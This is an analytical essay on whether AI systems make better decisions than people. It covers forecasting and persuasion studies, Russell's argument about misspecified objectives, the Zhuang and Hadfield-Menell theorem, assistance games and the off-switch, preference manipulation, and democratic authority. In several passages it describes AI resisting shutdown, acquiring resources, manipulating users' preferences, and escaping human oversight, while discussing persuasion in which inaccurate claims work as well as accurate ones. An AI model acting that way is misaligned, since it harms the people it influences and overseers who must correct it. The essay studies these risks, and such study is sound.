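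The November elections provided a little evidence that prediction markets could be more accurate. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that its forecasters had a better Brier score on 16 races (0.086) than the prediction market Polymarket (0.101). One race was still undecided, but the forecasters were ahead whichever way it went. Sixteen races on one night are a small sample, especially since a national swing can affect all of them together. The comparison did not include any AI system.

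### Persuasion

Persuasion is a series of decisions about what to say next, and researchers can score them by how much the listener changes. This score measures success at the persuader's goal, which the listener may not share. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and almost 19,000 conversations.

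In three of the experiments, a listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000.

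| Human persuaders | Number | Change in listeners' ratings, beyond a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment. On that basis, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The debaters were coached for about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant. Go professionals seem to have learned more from their machines, though they had years to do so.

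The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Conversations with more of these claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. With equal time, then, the AI chose its words no better than the debaters did, though it was still the more effective persuader in practice.

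In the fourth experiment, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive than a debater.

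*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. For persuasion, this goes further than the evidence. People lose nothing by changing their opinion of a policy, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is hardly against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests in their original essay, noting that people often give to charity voluntarily. A stricter test would involve trying to persuade people to do something that seriously harmed them, such as handing over their savings, but no ethics committee would approve it.

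The results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that speed was irrelevant in most fields, yet speed seems to explain the AI's whole advantage over the debaters. Trained people were also clearly not close to the limit of how much a short conversation can change someone's mind. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restated their position in September 2025, before any of these experiments began, so it does not address them.

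### People working with machines

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. They accept chess as an exception, because a human partner can hardly improve on the program's moves.

Forecasters seem to benefit from AI assistance. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The article also notes that professional forecasters use language models in their work. Matches between professionals and bots therefore partly compare people using AI with AI alone, and the near-tie in summer 2026 suggests that the people added little to what the best bots could already do.

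In the medical trials, GPT-4 helped doctors considerably with managing patients but barely helped them with diagnosis, and doctors using it never clearly outperformed GPT-4 alone. In bail hearings, judges often see an algorithm's recommendation and frequently overrule it. Whether overruling it improves decisions depends on how well judges can tell when the algorithm is wrong.

Improving on a machine's decisions by overruling some of them is hard when the machine is usually right. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right, and a doctor overrules it 20 times. She corrects eight of its ten mistakes but also changes 12 correct answers to wrong ones, so the final score is 86. If all mistakes are equally serious, she improves on the machine only when more than half of her changes are right. That would be much easier with a machine that was right only 60% of the time, and even random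 changes would lower the score by less.

### Decisions that are hard to score

All these comparisons needed many similar cases and results that arrived fairly soon. The most important decisions in running a company or a country often have neither. A company might make five large acquisitions in ten years. If a machine's choices succeeded 60% of the time and the board's 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 acquisitions chosen by each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They also couldn't observe how rejected acquisitions would have turned out, just as they can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

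Long-term forecasts are hard to test. Questions in the Metaculus Cup cover about four months. According to Hindustan Times, Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

Even an excellent forecaster may not be able to advise on what to do. A treasury considering a tax cut needs to know how unemployment would differ with and without it, and a forecast of next year's unemployment doesn't answer that. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and the institute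 was preparing a better test.

A government could still test parts of a large decision separately. It could ask its officials and a machine for monthly forecasts of unemployment and inflation, and score both over several years. The scores would show whose forecasts to trust, but not how much extra inflation to accept in return for lower unemployment.

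## Better by whose objective

A machine can make excellent decisions by the objective somebody gave it and still leave people worse off. Russell (2022) warns in *If We Succeed* that systems that are "better at making decisions" do not necessarily make better decisions if their objectives differ from ours. The bail study had a mild version of this problem because it scored judges mainly on missed court dates, and the judges may have had other aims too.

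### Russell's argument

The argument starts from Russell's definition of decision quality as expected utility, which does not require the utility function to be a sensible one.

The next premise is that the function may not match what people value. Russell, quoted by AI Impacts, calls human values "very difficult to pin down". Even a program that labels photographs raises the problem. In the Russell and Woodson interview, Russell says that people use about 20,000 visual categories, so there are about 400 million ways to mistake one for another, and nobody has written down how bad each mistake would be. Developers usually treat all mistakes as equal. Google did, and suffered for it when its software labelled a human being as a gorilla. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives with business contracts, which routinely leave cases out because covering everything would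 be impossible or too expensive. It concludes that researchers should expect a gap between the machine's objective and ours, and design for it.

A more capable machine achieves its stated objective more fully. If the objective includes only some of the things people care about, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalize this. Russell concludes that a smarter machine with the wrong objective produces a worse outcome.

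He adds that a capable system will try to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. A misstated objective can do harm even if the system does neither, but the mistake would be harder to correct if the machine resisted being switched off.

### Three plans for a bus service

Suppose a city asks a planning system to save as much money as possible on its buses. The city forgets to mention passengers. The figures are in millions of dollars a year:

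| Plan | Saving (the stated objective) | Loss to passengers (unlisted) | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge little-used stops | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| End the night buses | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Close the routes to outlying villages | 12 | 20 | −8 |

A planner that finds only the first two plans ends the night buses, which saves 8 and is worth 7 to the city and its passengers together. A more capable planner also finds the plan to close the village routes and chooses it, which saves 12 but is worth −8 to them. The more capable planner's decision is better by the stated objective because it saves more, but it is worse by 15 for the city and its passengers together.

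Russell's conclusion needs qualifying because greater ability does not always make things worse. A planner that had thought only of merging stops would have achieved 5, so discovering the night-bus plan was an improvement. In Go, greater ability poses no such danger, because winning is all anybody wants from a move. The danger arises when the plans that score highest on the stated objective also do serious harm that the objective leaves out.

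The planner would close the village routes even if it read every passenger survey and predicted the villagers' losses to the dollar, because its objective gives those losses no weight. Such information improves the probabilities in an expected-utility calculation but does not change the utilities. Looking further ahead can do harm by helping the planner discover plans like this one. The surveys would help only if the planner treated them as evidence of what the city wants.

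### When an incomplete objective always does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when leaving something out is certain to be costly. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People value L different attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each of them.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point, raising one means lowering another.
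- The machine's objective covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those.
- Nobody changes the objective, and the machine keeps going until it has raised the objective as far as possible.

They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower one of those attributes further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

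Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which a machine pursuing an incomplete objective will eventually push people down to any given level of utility, however low. First, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, when each extra unit of something is worth less and less compared with what must be given up to get it. Second, some attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. They also prove that without compactness, this outcome is not guaranteed for every incomplete objective.

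They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the four start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and the system maximises only revenue and engagement. On the way it might reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. It would then continue to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14. Somebody who checked halfway would conclude that the objective was working well. The final loss is small only because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero in this example. If well-being could, the loss could be far larger.

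The theorem gives no timescale for the damage, and its assumptions are strong. Real companies revise their objectives, and some things people value, such as honesty and a good reputation, may support each other instead of competing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that relaxing the assumptions can help. If the machine leaves every unlisted attribute unchanged, any gain on its objective is a real gain, though it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. People can also update the objective regularly to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement up to a point, provided the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react.

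### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. The machine would aim to satisfy people's preferences, but it would start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from what people do, including their choices, requests and commands. Russell calls this an assistance game, in which the machine has to pursue an objective that only the person knows.

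Suppose the bus planner assigns a 90% probability to the city caring only about savings and a 10% probability to it also counting passengers' losses. Closing the village routes then has an expected value of 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−8) = 10, and ending the night buses has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.9. If the planner cannot ask anybody, it will close the village routes, so uncertainty alone does not protect the villagers.

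If the planner can ask first, it will close the routes if the city does not count passengers' losses and end the night buses if the city does. The expected worth is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 7 = 11.5, so asking is worth 1.5. A planner that was certain only savings mattered would see no value in asking. More information can therefore repair a bad objective only if the machine is unsure of the objective and can learn about it before acting.

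A similar calculation gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it announces the closures, and an official cancels them if passengers' losses count, which leaves the buses as they were. The expected value is then 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 0 = 10.8, compared with 10 if the machine goes ahead without letting anyone interfere. This assumes that the official is always right. If she is wrong more than about 7% of the time, ignoring her has the higher expected value. Russell reports a general result that an uncertain machine has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off, but the benefit of letting them depends on how reliable the machine estimates them to be.

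### Inconsistent people

People often act against their own preferences. Russell points out that a machine that assumes a chess player is perfectly rational might infer from a losing move that he wanted to lose.

Behaviour depends on both what people want and how well they pursue it, but a machine observes only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the person chooses. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. Watching more games would not show which, because the proof applies even to a machine that can already predict the player's every move.

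Choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the player's preferences either. If you take any sensible account of the player and reverse both his preferences and his way of choosing, the new account predicts exactly the same moves and is about as simple. The machine therefore needs some assumptions that it cannot get from observation, such as that chess players usually want to win. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Designers could build the shared assumptions into the machine, but people don't agree about everything. Some think a heavy drinker really wants to drink and others think he really wants to stop, and a machine that had to serve him would need to act on one view or the other.

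### Preferences that change

A person may also want different things at different times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell coauthored, gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food, and the assistant can't follow both instructions.

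The machine may even cause the change. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at 100. If he rates being left alone at zero, a system that looks only one step ahead will leave him alone. A system that adds up his ratings over ten steps will manipulate him into believing, because the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

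Sticking to Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule can hold people to preferences they would be better off changing. A therapy chatbot that served only a patient's first preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a machine should do when preferences change. Each one either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that the machine would often do nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

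### Better for humanity

Even if a machine knew everyone's preferences perfectly, it would still have to combine them. Suppose three residents score three possible bus networks:

| Network | Ann | Ben | Cem | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Centre | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| South | 3 | 3 | 12 | 18 | 3 |

North would win a vote, because both Ann and Ben like it best. South has the highest total, and Centre gives the worst-off person the best result. The machine could follow any of these rules perfectly, and somebody who preferred another rule would still say it had made the wrong decision.

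A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 seems to favour totals. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, it assumes that the AI and all the people involved satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The AI's utility must then be a weighted sum:

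U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is the first person's utility from outcome x, and w₁ is the weight the AI gives that person. The theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would become should assume they were equally likely to become any of them.

Weighting people equally requires a common scale for their scores. Halving all of Cem's scores would not change any of his choices, so we cannot tell from his behaviour which set of scores is right. But halving them would reduce South's total to 12, and North would win with 14.5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons between people are easy, since one person's severe illness matters more than the inconvenience to another of wearing a mask. They argue that such comparisons need a moral justification, which utility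 theory cannot provide.

People also disagree about morality, not just about what would benefit them. For example, they disagree about whether 10 billion people with a welfare of 5 each would be better than 5 billion with a welfare of 8 each, which is less welfare in total but more per person. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, cites theorems that appear to show that any formal definition of what is good for a population violates strong moral intuitions. He concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense. But a system that allocates hospital beds has to make trade-offs even if nobody writes them down, and people can object more easily to a written rule.

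Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI systems follow standards that the people affected negotiate for each role. Self-driving cars, for example, should obey the rules of the road. This seems more practical, because people can often agree on a speed limit even if they could never agree on how to rank every possible future. When people cannot agree on standards, the paper suggests using the ones they would hypothetically accept, but somebody then has to decide what those are.

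"Better for humanity" is still a meaningful phrase. A cheap vaccine that prevents a terrible disease is better on almost any way of combining people's interests. But when a decision helps some people and harms others, whether it is better may depend on how much weight each person's interests get. More intelligence would not reveal a uniquely correct set of weights unless one exists.

### Advice and authority

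Even if everyone agreed on the objective, and a machine had been shown to pursue it better than any person, it would not follow that the machine should decide. A patient can accept that her surgeon knows far more than she does and still refuse the operation. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026).

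Some philosophers are more favourable to deference. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A hiker who wants to get down a mountain safely has good reason to obey a guide, and she doesn't need to understand his reasoning if she can check his record. Jason Brennan argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting political participation, and Rost describes rule by a superintelligence as the extreme version of this view. Democracies already let unelected central bankers set interest rates.

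A related argument for trusting machines that cannot explain themselves is that most people would choose a medical treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) replies that we should care how powerful institutions reach a decision and whether they have the authority to make it, as well as what they decide. The patient in the medical example also makes her own choice, so the example supports taking a machine's advice but not giving it power over her. Someone who loses a welfare payment has made no such choice. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes a report on US agencies noting that the law generally requires officials to explain such decisions.

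Other objections would apply even to a machine that always explained itself. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if that person never does. On this view, a benevolent superintelligence would dominate its subjects unless they could effectively challenge it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that political authority depends on conditional consent among roughly equal people, and that nobody would feel qualified to resist a supposedly superintelligent judgment. The second claim goes a little too far, since voters regularly dismiss governments whose economists they could not out-argue. But they can do so partly because they notice when prices rise or jobs disappear.

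Rost argues that nearly all existing safeguards depend on people understanding those in power well enough to judge them. A parliament can monitor its central bank and change the bank's powers, but a superintelligence might understand parliament far better than parliament understood it. Rost applied six tests, including accountability and the ability to shut the system down, to a hypothetical superintelligence with limited powers. In his judgment, it failed four of them for structural reasons. He thinks better institutions could fix two of these failures, but the other two, on public justification and freedom from domination, need new political theory.

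Raz's standard has the same weakness, because it requires a record that people can check. People can soon see whether a machine predicts traffic well, so deferring to it about traffic lights is fairly safe. But success with traffic lights would be poor evidence that it was right about pensions, where results take decades.

People also have to remain able to reverse a decision. In the Russell and Woodson interview, Russell suggests a machine that understood us well might tell us to tie our own shoelaces, as parents tell their children, so that we kept our skills and independence. He worries that people would refuse and build machines that always helped. If a city left its bus network to a machine for thirty years, it might still have the legal right to overrule the machine but no longer have any staff who knew how to plan a route.
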